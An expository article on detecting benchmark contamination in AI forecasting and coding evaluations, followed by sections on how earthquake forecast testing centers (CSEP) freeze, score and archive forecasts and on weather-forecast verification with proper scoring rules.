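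The proof depends on putting no limits on how honest performance changes over time, so its result would matter less if the recency effect were small in practice. Zhang and Stadie measured the effect in GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3. They used questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark, that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. If the published cutoffs are right, none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. They scored each forecast by how much lower its Brier loss was than that of a crowd forecast made before the question resolved. Then they split each model's questions at the median date and compared the two halves, as an auditor would compare questions from before and after a cutoff.

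Four of the five models scored significantly higher on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor relying on these gaps would have wrongly flagged all four for contamination, although they could not have seen the questions. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest period to compare. When the researchers limited the comparison to that period, which began in March 2026, the gaps for all five models fell to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. This also suggests that the published cutoffs were about right, because a model with an understated cutoff should have kept a larger gap than the others.

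Zhang and Stadie attribute the original gaps to recency. Changes in the question mix or the crowd's accuracy could also have contributed, but either way the gaps would be a false alarm about contamination.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

The first remedy is regression discontinuity, a method economists use when a rule takes effect at a sharp threshold. It assumes that performance without contamination changes gradually, so a question that resolves on September 2 should not be much harder than one that resolves on August 30. But access to leaked outcomes stops at the training cutoff.

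Just after the cutoff, the observed loss is m₀(0). Just before it, the observed loss is m₀(0) − L(0⁻), where L(0⁻) is the benefit from leaks immediately before the cutoff. Subtracting the second from the first removes the honest loss:

J = m(0⁺) − m(0⁻) = L(0⁻).

An upward jump in the loss therefore measures leakage, without any assumption about how strong the recency effect is. In practice, an auditor has to average over a window, for example 90 days on each side. The window has to be wide enough to include enough questions but narrow enough to limit the effect of gradual changes.

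The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate leakage over the whole period before it, the auditor would have to extend the honest loss curve backwards, and Zhang and Stadie found that their data on coding problems did not support such an extension. Leakage near the cutoff may be unusually small, because few reports about the last few weeks before it have reached the web yet. Some questions that resolve soon after the cutoff are also practically decided before it, such as a lawsuit after closing arguments. Both effects shrink the jump, so a small jump does not rule out large leaks further back. Developers usually publish cutoffs only to the nearest month.

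### Comparing with a clean model

The second remedy, difference-in-differences, uses a clean control model to measure how much honest performance changes over time. Let Δ be a model's average loss after the target model's cutoff minus its average loss before it. For the target, Δ contains both the honest change and the inflation B, because leaks made the earlier loss too low. For a clean control, Δ contains only the honest change. If that change is the same for both models, then

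B = Δ(target) − Δ(control).

The control can be weaker than the target, because a constant difference in skill cancels out. It must be clean over the whole period, and the auditor has to weight the questions so that both models get the same mix before and after the cutoff. The hardest condition to meet is that performance without contamination changes equally in both models, because a control that is clean on questions from before the target's cutoff usually has an earlier cutoff, so its knowledge becomes outdated sooner.

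*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models with two specialized time-series models at forecasting 120 weekly series of Google search interest, in periods before and after the language models' shared cutoff of June 2024. It measures each model's error relative to that of a simple forecasting rule. The error of Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.514 before the cutoff to 0.594 after it, or about 15%, and that of DeepSeek-V3 rose by 12%. The errors of the time-series models, TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0, whose training data ruled out leaks in either period, rose by less than 2%.

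TimesFM's error rose from 0.563 to 0.573, so using it as the control gives an estimate for Gemini of 0.080 − 0.010 = 0.070. This comparison shows that the series did not simply become harder to predict, but the 0.070 still includes both recency and leakage. TimesFM is a time-series model that learned from numbers. It has no knowledge of current affairs that could go out of date, so it cannot share a language model's recency effect.

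Zhang and Stadie produced the same problem on purpose. Before calculating any results, they chose GPT-5 as the control for their main target, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, because the two models had similar patterns of accuracy on questions that neither could have seen. The estimated inflation was 0.020, well within the margin of error. When they used GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose knowledge ends in 2021, as the control, the estimate rose to 0.055. That was not significant either, but a control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge would be expected to raise the estimate.

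### Testing the remedies on planted leaks

The twin models from the previous section can be used to test whether scores reveal contamination. The correct answer is known because only one of the models was exposed to the outcomes of the planted questions. All these questions resolved before the artificial cutoff of April 2026.

Within 90 days of that date, the informed twin's jump was +0.052 and the clean twin's was +0.012. At a date 120 days earlier, where there should be no jump, the informed twin's estimate was −0.014. The method detected the leak and dated it correctly.

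However, the jump overstated the size of the inflation, which averaged 0.024 per question, less than half the jump. In the planted documents, 83% of the outcomes were "no", and the informed twin became about 9 percentage points more inclined to answer "no", even to questions it had read nothing about. This did little harm to its forecasts before the cutoff, where fewer than a fifth of the answers were "yes", but raised its loss by 0.028 after the cutoff, where more than a third were. Part of the jump therefore came from worse forecasts after the cutoff, not from inflated scores before it. Zhang and Stadie advise reading a jump as the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, not as an amount that an auditor can simply subtract from the score.

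The twin experiment also doesn't show that the jump is better than the ordinary check. A plain comparison of scores before and after the artificial cutoff separated the twins even more clearly, giving +0.053 for the informed twin and +0.001 for the clean one. The remedies matter when recency creates a false gap, which it did not do in this experiment. For difference-in-differences, the 95% intervals in the researchers' simulations contained the true inflation 94% to 100% of the time, but the simulated models were designed to satisfy the method's assumptions.

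### Findings on released models

Zhang and Stadie first applied their methods to older models on LiveCodeBench, where contamination was already well documented. Using newer models as controls, they found that GPT-4o's pass rate was 9.0 percentage points higher just before its October 2023 cutoff than just after it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap at its April 2024 cutoff was 9.5 points. Neither model had a significant jump at any other date tested.

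The same test gave a strange result for GPT-5, a statistically significant jump of −11.9 points. Leakage is unlikely to make a model that much worse. The method assumes that performance without leakage changes equally in the tested model and the controls, and Zhang and Stadie conclude that this assumption failed for GPT-5. The negative sign made the failure obvious, but a mismatch of the same size in the other direction could have been mistaken for leakage.

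The researchers tested four models on forecasting questions at each model's own cutoff, with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls, and found no significant jump in scores.

| Model | Training cutoff | Estimated jump | Smallest jump the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
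| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

The last column matters more than the absence of significant results. It gives 2.8 times the standard error, which is the effect size a test has about an 80% chance of detecting. The twin deliberately given leaked outcomes had a jump of 0.052, so none of these four tests could have reliably detected contamination of that size.

Difference-in-differences gave similar results. Qwen3.5 and four other models did better on the older questions, but after comparison with GPT-5, none had significantly positive inflation. The smallest effects these tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098. The tests could also miss leaks in Qwen3.5. Alibaba gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the July 2025 boundary that the researchers chose probably lies inside the training period, and leaks that helped equally on both sides of that date would cancel out.

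One positive result came from a better control, the forecasts that models submitted to ForecastBench before the questions resolved. These forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers to past questions with archived forecasts by two related OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124.

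This design was more sensitive than the one in the table. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 have cutoffs in January 2026, so they may have memorized some of the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, and subtracting their scores would have hidden part of its leakage. But the evidence is not overwhelming, because only 60 questions fell before the cutoff and the test compares answers about the past with forecasts made in real time. When Zhang and Stadie tested dates at which no model had a cutoff, they still found jumps of up to 0.048. They call the GPT-5.5 result a signature of leakage, not an accusation. Contamination is the most likely explanation, though its size is uncertain.

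### Can detectors find the leaked items directly?

An auditor could test only whether the model has seen the material, without measuring how much its scores are inflated. Zhang and Stadie tried a detector that needs only forecasts and outcomes. A partial leak pulls a forecast toward the outcome but not all the way, so high forecasts still tend to be too low and low ones too high. The detector measures this as the covariance between the forecast P and its remaining error, Y − P, where Y is the outcome. The covariance is zero without a leak, positive with a partial one, and zero if the model remembers the outcome perfectly.

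Overconfident models show the opposite pattern. Among the twins, the raw covariance was negative for every group of questions, and the researchers could detect the leak only after correcting for overconfidence and subtracting the clean twin's value. The correction was too unstable to use on released models.

Most detectors work on text. Membership tests try to tell whether a passage was in the training data, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 such tests on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data anyone can search. It matched passages from the training data with unseen ones of similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar quality and date. It excluded passages from the unseen group if 20% or more of their 13-word sequences occurred in the training data.

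The usual measure of such tests is the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The best methods reached an average of 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, compares how well the model predicts a text with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. Methods that prompt the model to complete a passage or pick out the original wording did no better than guessing.

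An AUC of 0.68 is not much use for judging single items. If the scores of leaked and clean items follow two bell curves of equal width, a test with that AUC finds only about 16% of the leaked items when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of the clean ones.

The arithmetic benchmark GSM8K was an important exception. The more effective methods averaged 0.88 on it, and the best were close to perfect on the largest model. Shi and colleagues found that repetition in the training data did not explain this. So an auditor may well be able to detect exposure to some benchmarks, given access to the model's word probabilities and a set of similar items that the model has certainly not seen. Such items may not exist for a benchmark that is entirely public, and newly written ones may differ in style.

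Such differences can ruin the test. When the researchers used unmatched passages, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, and the direction varied. For mathematical web pages, one method's AUC rose by 0.29 while another's fell by 0.31. Several earlier studies had used old texts as the training examples and recent texts as the unseen ones, so a detector could tell them apart by date without recognizing anything from training. Much the same confusion of time with exposure undermines the before-and-after check.

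Access to a model's internal workings helps somewhat. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect training files in two code models. The winning method, which also examined activity inside the network, reached AUCs of 0.773 and 0.753. The other entry and the organizers' three standard methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61. Outsiders do not have this access to commercial models. Katzy and colleagues also point out that even the winning method would either miss most of the files the model had seen or discard many it had not.

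Reciting a benchmark's questions and answers, as Baidu's model did with HumanEval, is much stronger evidence of contamination than any of these scores. But auditors cannot rely on recitation, since a model can benefit from a leak without reciting anything. Even a perfect membership test would not measure how much a leak inflated a score, because the model may have been able to solve the leaked items anyway.

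### What an audit can replace

Audits are most useful for results that nobody can repeat under better conditions, such as the published scores of a withdrawn model. They can expose heavy contamination and give reason to doubt a developer's stated cutoff. Where a well-matched clean control exists, an auditor can also correct a score by adding the estimated inflation back to the measured loss, as long as they report the interval and the assumption behind the correction.

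An audit cannot certify that a test was clean, because leaks too small for it to detect may still be large enough to change a ranking. Zhang and Stadie recommend testing on future outcomes whenever that is practical, since leaked outcomes then cannot inflate scores. Their most sensitive audit also depended on earlier tests of this kind, because it needed forecasts from other models that ForecastBench had stored before the answers existed. An auditor cannot create such a record afterwards.

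## How do earthquake forecast testing centers work?

Seismologists struggled with the problem of testing models on known outcomes long before AI developers did, and they set up testing centers to deal with it. An earthquake forecast gives the number of earthquakes a model expects in a given area, period and magnitude range (magnitude is a logarithmic measure of size). Governments and insurers use these forecasts to write building codes, set premiums and plan for emergencies. A testing center is an independent body that holds frozen forecasts, or the software that produces them, and scores the forecasts by fixed rules against the earthquakes that follow.

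Before these centers existed, seismologists mostly fitted their models to past earthquakes and judged the fit themselves. Each group used its own preferred region, period, magnitude scale and dataset, so published successes were hard to compare. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) describes a history "riddled with controversies, disputes and biased inferences", many of which peer review could not settle. It also warns that modelers may unknowingly build their knowledge of the test data into a model. A time-split test, which seismologists call pseudo-prospective, does not prevent this, because the modeler already knows about the held-back earthquakes.

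### From one contest to four centers

In the early 2000s, the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC) and the United States Geological Survey started the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models project, or RELM. Research groups had to submit forecasts for California before January 1, 2006, and the test ran for five years. Some groups based their forecasts on the locations of past earthquakes, and others on the movement of mapped faults or measurements of how the ground deforms. In *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts*, Turcotte, Holliday and Rundle call RELM the first competitive comparison of prospective earthquake forecasts.

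SCEC turned the contest into a permanent program, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), with money from the W. M. Keck Foundation. Its first testing center opened in Los Angeles in September 2007. SCEC's *Release of CSEP Testing Center Software* (2007) lists 19 five-year RELM models and two models that produced a new forecast every day. Centers in New Zealand, Japan and Switzerland followed. By 2018 the four centers were testing more than 400 models and model versions (Michael and Werner, *Preface to the Focus Section*, 2018). CSEP has since been moving from central servers to open software that any research group can run.

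### The rules

The RELM group had set four goals for a testing center. The first, a controlled environment, stops modelers from adjusting a forecast once the test has begun. Transparency lets outsiders see what the center did, comparability means all models are tested on the same task, and reproducibility means someone else can repeat the evaluation. Each rule mainly serves one of these goals.

| Rule | How CSEP applies it | Main goal |
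|---|---|---|
| Same region, grid and magnitude range for all | Participants agree on them before the test | Comparability |
| One authoritative earthquake catalog | In Italy, the official bulletin of INGV, the national geophysics institute; modelers and testers may not reinterpret its entries | Transparency |
| Complete submissions | Modelers hand in a number for every cell, or source code that produces the numbers | Controlled environment |
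| Freeze | Nobody may change a submission after the start | Controlled environment |
| Automated scoring | Software runs the agreed tests on a schedule | Comparability |
| Archive and publication | The center keeps forecasts, input data and results | Reproducibility |

The RELM grid leaves little room for interpretation. It divides California and a margin around it into 7,682 cells, each a tenth of a degree (roughly 10 kilometers) on a side, and each cell has 41 magnitude bins from 4.95 upward. A forecast therefore consists of about 315,000 expected earthquake counts, and a modeler can't later count an earthquake 50 kilometers from the forecast location as a success.

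Daily forecasts need a different kind of submission, because tomorrow's forecast depends on today's earthquakes. Modelers submit a program, and the center runs it unchanged every day on the updated catalog.

A bug in frozen code can spoil a test. *Prospective CSEP evaluation* (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a bug in the submitted code made one daily model, ETES, forecast 342 times as many earthquakes as occurred. Its developers fixed the bug in 2012, during a damaging series of earthquakes in the Emilia region, but the rules excluded the new version from the five-year results. The test therefore showed that the software was faulty and revealed almost nothing about the theory behind the model. The rule is still right, since a center that accepted repairs during a test would also have to decide which ones were improvements made with hindsight. A better protection is a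 trial run on past earthquakes before the deadline. Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, ran one for twelve of the Italian long-term forecasts, partly to check that the submitted numbers were what the modelers had intended. They could not include forecasts that depend on the starting date, because they did not have the software to generate them for earlier periods.

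CSEP freezes forecasts but not scoring methods. It adds new tests while experiments are running and applies them to old forecasts. Taroni and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that the forecasts still predate the data. They concede that some modelers might object, and compare them to a basketball player who would have played differently if he had known which statistics people would later use. New tests cannot leak outcomes into a frozen forecast, but freezing the models does not stop analysts from choosing a score after seeing which models it favors.

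### The number test and its relatives

CSEP first tests whether the observed earthquakes are consistent with a forecast. The number test uses only the total count. It assumes a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a known average rate. If a forecast expects λ earthquakes, the probability of exactly n is

P(n) = λⁿe^(−λ) / n!

Suppose a forecast expected 20 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in California during the RELM period. The actual number was 31. The probability of 31 or more is 1 minus the sum of P(0) to P(30), with λ = 20, which comes to about 0.013. A two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% in each tail, so the forecast fails.

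However, earthquakes are not independent, because one can trigger others. They therefore cluster, and their numbers vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Werner and colleagues counted Italian earthquakes in 20 five-year periods from 1907 to 2006 and found a mean of 8.55 and a variance of 23.73. Four of the 20 counts fell outside the Poisson distribution's 95% range, where one would be expected.

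The choice of distribution can change whether a forecast passes. A negative binomial distribution has an adjustable variance. If the California forecast had used one with the same ratio of variance to mean as the Italian counts, the probability of 31 or more earthquakes would have been about 9%, and the forecast would have passed. Taroni and colleagues kept the Poisson distribution for the Italian results but lowered the threshold for failure from CSEP's customary 5% to 1%. That is a reasonable correction, but the best five-year model, HAZFX_BPT, passed the number test only because of it, with a p-value of 0.02.

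The space test evaluates only the locations in a forecast. The center scales the forecast to the observed number of earthquakes, so that the total doesn't affect the result, then simulates many sets of earthquakes from it. For each simulated set and for the real one, the center computes the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gives to those locations. The forecast fails if nearly all the simulated sets have a higher log-likelihood than the real one, because this means the earthquakes happened in places where the forecast gave them a low probability.

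The magnitude test checks whether the forecast distribution of earthquake magnitudes matches the observed one. Two Italian three-month models failed it because their forecasts made earthquakes about 16 times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, while the observed factor was about 9.

An early likelihood test, which combined the number, place and size of earthquakes in one figure, was poorly designed. Clements, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer (2011), in *Residual Analysis Methods for Space-Time Point Processes*, found that it mostly repeated the number test. It could also miss large errors. A daily model for California got the best possible result even though it had forecast significantly too many earthquakes. Simulations from such a forecast contain many earthquakes, and each additional one usually lowers the likelihood, so the real record, with fewer earthquakes, looked unusually probable.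 Later evaluations have used a version that fixes the number of earthquakes first.

### Comparing two forecasts

A vague forecast can pass all these tests, so CSEP also compares forecasts in pairs. The usual measure is the information gain per earthquake. Let N be the number of observed earthquakes, let a_i and b_i be the rates that forecasts A and B gave for the bin in which earthquake i occurred, and let A_total and B_total be the numbers of earthquakes they expected overall. Then

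gain of A over B = (1/N) · Σ (ln a_i − ln b_i) − (A_total − B_total)/N.

The first term is larger when A gives higher rates than B where earthquakes happened. The second lowers the score as A's expected total rises above B's. Suppose 31 earthquakes occurred, B's expected total was also 31, and A's rates are all double B's. The first term is then ln 2, or 0.69, and the second is (62 − 31)/31 = 1, so A's net gain per earthquake is −0.31. If the two totals are equal, a gain of 0.69 means that A's rates for the observed earthquakes were twice B's, as a geometric average. A paired significance test then shows whether the differences over individual earthquakes could be due to chance.

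Because information gain is logarithmic, a few severe misses can greatly lower a model's score. HALM, an Italian five-year model, forecast most of the earthquakes well and a few extremely badly. It ranked seventeenth of 19 on information gain but second on a score that limits how much a model can lose on each bet. Which ranking is more useful depends on how much harm a missed earthquake does.

### Results in California, Italy and New Zealand

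A simple model called HKJ, after its developers Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, won the first Californian test. It spreads the location of each small earthquake since 1981, down to magnitude 2, over the surrounding area. The method rests on the assumption that large earthquakes will happen where small ones have been frequent. Over 2006–2010, HKJ was more informative than models that used fault maps or ground deformation.

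HKJ's competitors could still contain information that it lacked. Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2014), in *Regional earthquake likelihood models II*, combined HKJ with other RELM forecasts and fitted the combinations to the earthquakes of the same five years. After a penalty for the number of fitted parameters, their best three-model hybrid gained 0.35 per earthquake over HKJ for the whole region, and another hybrid gained 0.79 for southern California. These gains correspond to 1.4 and 2.2 times HKJ's rates. The researchers said the result needed prospective confirmation.

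Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, scored 16 hybrid models and six original models on the 40 target earthquakes of 2011–2020. No hybrid was significantly more informative than the HKJ model alone, which they attribute to fits that did not remain stable over time. Forty earthquakes are too few to rule out a small real advantage, but the hybrids' large retrospective gains were clearly a poor guide to their prospective performance.

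Most models in that test also predicted too many earthquakes, partly because California became quieter. It averaged 6.2 target earthquakes a year in 2006–2010 and 4 a year over the following ten years. A forecast that matched the 2006–2010 rate exactly would have predicted 62 earthquakes for those ten years. Under the Poisson assumption, the probability of 40 or fewer would be about 0.2%, so even this forecast would have failed the number test.

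Italy began three experiments in 2009 and 2010. Over five years, the daily models faced 97 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more.

| Daily model | Forecast number divided by observed number | Space test, p-value | Information gain per earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETAS_LM | 1.14 | 0.17 | 2.99 |
| STEP_NG | 0.86 | 0.001 | 1.10 |
| STEP_LG | 1.24 | below 0.001 | 1.09 |
| ETES (faulty code) | 342 | below 0.001 | −333 |

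The gains in the table, calculated from Taroni and colleagues' totals, are relative to Italy's official long-term hazard model. ETAS_LM belongs to a family of models in which every earthquake can trigger others. Larger earthquakes trigger more, and the effect fades over time. ETAS_LM's gain of 2.99 means that it forecast the observed earthquakes at about 20 times the reference model's rate. Both STEP models forecast aftershocks in too small an area during the Emilia earthquakes. Taroni and colleagues also combined the daily models into ensembles, two of which did about as well as ETAS_LM. They left out ETES because the test had exposed its bug, so the ensembles were not fully prospective.

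All three of the three-month models failed the space test, but the timing was unlucky. The Emilia earthquakes struck in late May and June 2012, at the end of a forecasting window that had opened on April 1, and the models' forecasts could not be updated to include them until July.

The five-year models were tested on only 14 earthquakes, ten of them from the Emilia series. HAZFX_BPT, which uses faults and historical earthquakes, did best. Models like HKJ, which smooth recent small earthquakes, were near the bottom, although that approach had won in California. A few decades of instrument readings apparently gave too little warning of an earthquake series in a normally quiet area. One month's earthquakes could have produced this ranking by chance, so the next five years were important. In *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona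 and colleagues found that the rankings remained stable over ten years. The best models used fault information and catalogs covering more than a century. No model described the spatial clustering adequately.

*New Zealand Earthquake Forecast Testing Centre* (Gerstenberger and Rhoades, 2010) reports that the centre began by testing seven models on earthquakes from the start of 2008. The daily models forecast earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, and the three-month and five-year models forecast earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. Test results for 2009–2017 showed which version of EEPAS, a model that treats every earthquake as a possible precursor of a larger one, performed best. Forecasters also used models under CSEP evaluation during the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010–2012 and the Kaikoura earthquakes of 2016. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that clustering models gave probabilities 100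 to 1,000 times those of constant-rate models for large aftershock sequences in several regions.

### How far to trust tests on past earthquakes

Unlike the Californian hybrids, some models performed in prospective tests as their retrospective results suggested. In Italy, models that infer danger from local variations in the ratio of small to large earthquakes did badly in both the retrospective and prospective tests. A worldwide hybrid called GEAR1, which combines past earthquakes with ground deformation, outperformed both of its components in two years of prospective testing. Most of these cases fit a suggestion by Werner and colleagues that a model is probably poor if it cannot explain the past, but may explain the past well only because it was fitted to it.

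Physics-based aftershock models deserve only cautious credit. The first generation did poorly on the aftershocks of the 1992 Landers earthquake in California. A second generation did much better on the Canterbury earthquakes, but both tests were retrospective.

In *EarthquakeNPP*, Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024) examined a benchmark that many neural network models of earthquakes had used. The benchmark alternated between training and test periods, so a model could train on the aftershocks of an earthquake that it then had to "forecast". It also excluded the period around Japan's magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011 as an outlier. Stockman and colleagues built new datasets for California, split them chronologically and tested five neural models that had earlier been reported to perform well. None outperformed ETAS, the established type of clustering model.

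### Too few earthquakes

Most limits of the testing centers come from a lack of data. People need forecasts of large earthquakes, but these are rare, and Schorlemmer and colleagues say that meaningful tests of some ideas about them could take decades or centuries in a single region. A single earthquake can refute a model that assigned it zero probability, but strictly speaking, nobody can confirm a 50-year forecast until the 50 years are over.

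Centers can get more data by including smaller earthquakes. In Italy, lowering the threshold from magnitude 4.95 to 3.95 raised the number of earthquakes used to test forecasts from 14 to 97. But the results then mostly reflect how well a model forecasts earthquakes that do little damage. Centers can also test over a larger area, up to the whole globe, although a model that works worldwide may be wrong about a particular fault.

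Clustering reduces the information further. Five of Italy's 14 large earthquakes fell in the same grid cell, so a model's score depended heavily on the rate it had given that cell. Bayona and colleagues tried a score that counts only whether a cell had any earthquake at all. This made the results much less sensitive to clusters, but most models still failed the space test, so the Poisson assumption was not their only problem.

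### Keeping a test running for years

Even the official earthquake catalog changes over time. Werner, Helmstetter and colleagues (2009), in *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California*, could not exactly reproduce the published HKJ results because the agency that maintains the catalog had since added, deleted and reprocessed past events. They concluded that only a stored copy of the data guarantees reproducibility. They also removed 21 underground nuclear explosions from the catalog, nine of them of magnitude 5 or more, and found programming errors in HKJ. The frozen HKJ forecast nevertheless remained the standard that other forecasts had to beat.

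Keeping forecasting software running for years is also difficult. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* covers 27 models that issued regularly updated forecasts between August 2007 and August 2018. In its supplement, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues report that system failures permanently destroyed some of the forecasts, especially after 2016, and that a licensing problem ended the run of one model, STEP. A lost daily forecast is hard to replace because rerunning the program later reproduces it only if the code, settings and earthquake catalog match the originals.

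These problems are one reason for CSEP's present form. Iturrieta, Savran and colleagues (2026), in *floatCSEP*, write that the original centers tied data management closely to local hardware, and that outsiders often needed advanced technical skills to reproduce an experiment. CSEP first released pyCSEP, a set of programs for scoring forecasts. Its newer application, floatCSEP, runs an experiment from one configuration file. It fetches the catalog, runs each model in a container (a package that includes the software the model needs), scores the forecasts and writes a report. Another command repeats a finished experiment and compares the two sets of results. floatCSEP makes a center easier to copy, but someone still has to keep the center running for ten years.

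In *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used the archive to rescore three of the Italian daily models and two ensembles, this time on weekly forecasts. An ensemble came first on one standard score, and the model behind ETAS_LM came first on another. They also found that several models were poorly calibrated, meaning their expected numbers did not match the observed frequencies.

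Researchers can also replace a model before a long test of it ends. UCERF2, an official forecast used in California's building codes and insurance rates, did well on the earthquakes of 2007–2016, but its successor had already come out in 2014. The older results were still useful, because HKJ's success had led the successor's developers to include its smoothing method.

### Which rules suit AI models

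AI testers could use the freeze and the archive almost unchanged. They would have to freeze the whole system, including its instructions and tools, and keep every answer so that others can score it again later. The most sensitive audit of GPT-5.5 was possible because ForecastBench had stored forecasts that could be scored again.

Keeping a model unchanged during a test is harder when it runs outside the testing center. CSEP has mostly tested models that run inside its own centers, where nobody can change them during the test. Schorlemmer and colleagues treat outside forecasts as a separate case that requires secure transfer and a record of versions, and they concede that undocumented forecasts may still be biased. Most commercial AI models would fall into this second group, because the tester can only send questions to the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone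 can download, the tester can store a copy before the test begins.

CSEP's rule of openness about the test itself does not carry over to AI evaluations. CSEP can publish its region, grid, catalog and scoring code years in advance because the earthquakes it will score forecasts against have not happened yet, so their outcomes cannot leak. A written test item exists before any model answers it. Its author and reviewers know the solution, and if the tested model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives the question during the test. An AI testing center can publish its rules, but it must keep its items secret until it has frozen the models, and it should treat each item as exposed after using it. Questions about future events are the most similar to earthquake forecasts, since their answers do not exist yet.

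Participants also have no control over the earthquakes used to test their forecasts. People write AI test items, so they can make one year's test harder than the last, favor a certain style of problem or get an answer wrong. Official earthquake catalogs have errors too, but their compilers do not choose where earthquakes occur.

AI models also need shorter tests than earthquake forecasts do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Claude Fable 5, so a five-year test would mostly measure models that few people still use. AI testers can compensate for the shorter period by using more items, since they can write hundreds in the time it takes California to have one moderate earthquake. But those items can still be clustered. Fifty questions about the same election are no more independent than the ten earthquakes in Emilia, and a model that misjudges the election may get most of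 them wrong.

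## What does weather forecasting teach about scoring a prospective test?

Meteorologists have had far more practice at scoring forecasts than seismologists, because they get new outcomes every day, while seismologists may wait ten years for forty usable earthquakes. Weather services store each forecast when they issue it and later score it against observations, a routine they call verification. AI testers can adopt most of this routine, but the scoring methods need some adapting because weather forecasters state probabilities, while most AI tests only mark answers right or wrong.

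### A record nobody can revise

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) continually monitors its operational forecasts and publishes the statistics, according to its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. Researchers can also compare its forecasts with those of other centers in TIGGE, a shared archive that began under a World Meteorological Organization program. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) reports that 13 centers have contributed ensembles to the archive since October 2006. An ensemble is a set of forecasts started from slightly different conditions to show the range of possible weather.

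The centers have changed their models during those twenty years, but the old forecasts are still available, so anyone can score them again with a better method. Similarly, an AI tester who stores a model's answers can regrade them without running the model again if someone finds an error in the answer key.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and her employer penalizes her by the distance between her stated probability q and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). Her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so she does best by saying rain is certain even though she doesn't believe it.

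A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Its expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they believe. The Brier score, the squared difference between probability and outcome, is proper. If the believed probability is p and the reported one is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q = p.

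The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 70% rain forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. The two scores differ most for confident errors, because the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1 but the logarithmic penalty is infinite when an event the forecaster called impossible happens.

More than one score is proper, so testers still have to choose among them. Brehmer and colleagues explain that a proper score for expected earthquake counts is in effect an average over users who act at different thresholds. The quadratic score weights all thresholds equally, while a score based on the Poisson likelihood gives more weight to low ones. Low thresholds matter more for earthquakes because the expected number of damaging ones is always small. Testers should therefore choose a score to suit a particular use, and do so before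 they see which model does best on it.

Pass-or-fail marking is closer to the faulty rain score. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or a blank earns 0, a model should always guess, and its score won't separate knowledge from lucky guesses. A tester can fix this by deducting k points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 75% for k = 3. The tester has to tell the model the penalty in advance, because it changes when the model should answer.

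### What a Brier score consists of

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain on ten days and it rains on six of them. She gives a 0.2 chance on another ten days and it rains on two. Her average Brier score is 0.22, which by itself is hard to interpret. Meteorologists split it by grouping the days with the same forecast:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast and how often it rained in that group. The gap is 0.2 for the first group and zero for the second, so the term is (0.04 + 0)/2 = 0.02. Despite its name, a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' rain frequencies, 0.6 and 0.2, lie from the overall frequency of 0.4. Both are 0.2 away, which gives 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the score of someone who says 40% every day. Together,

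0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

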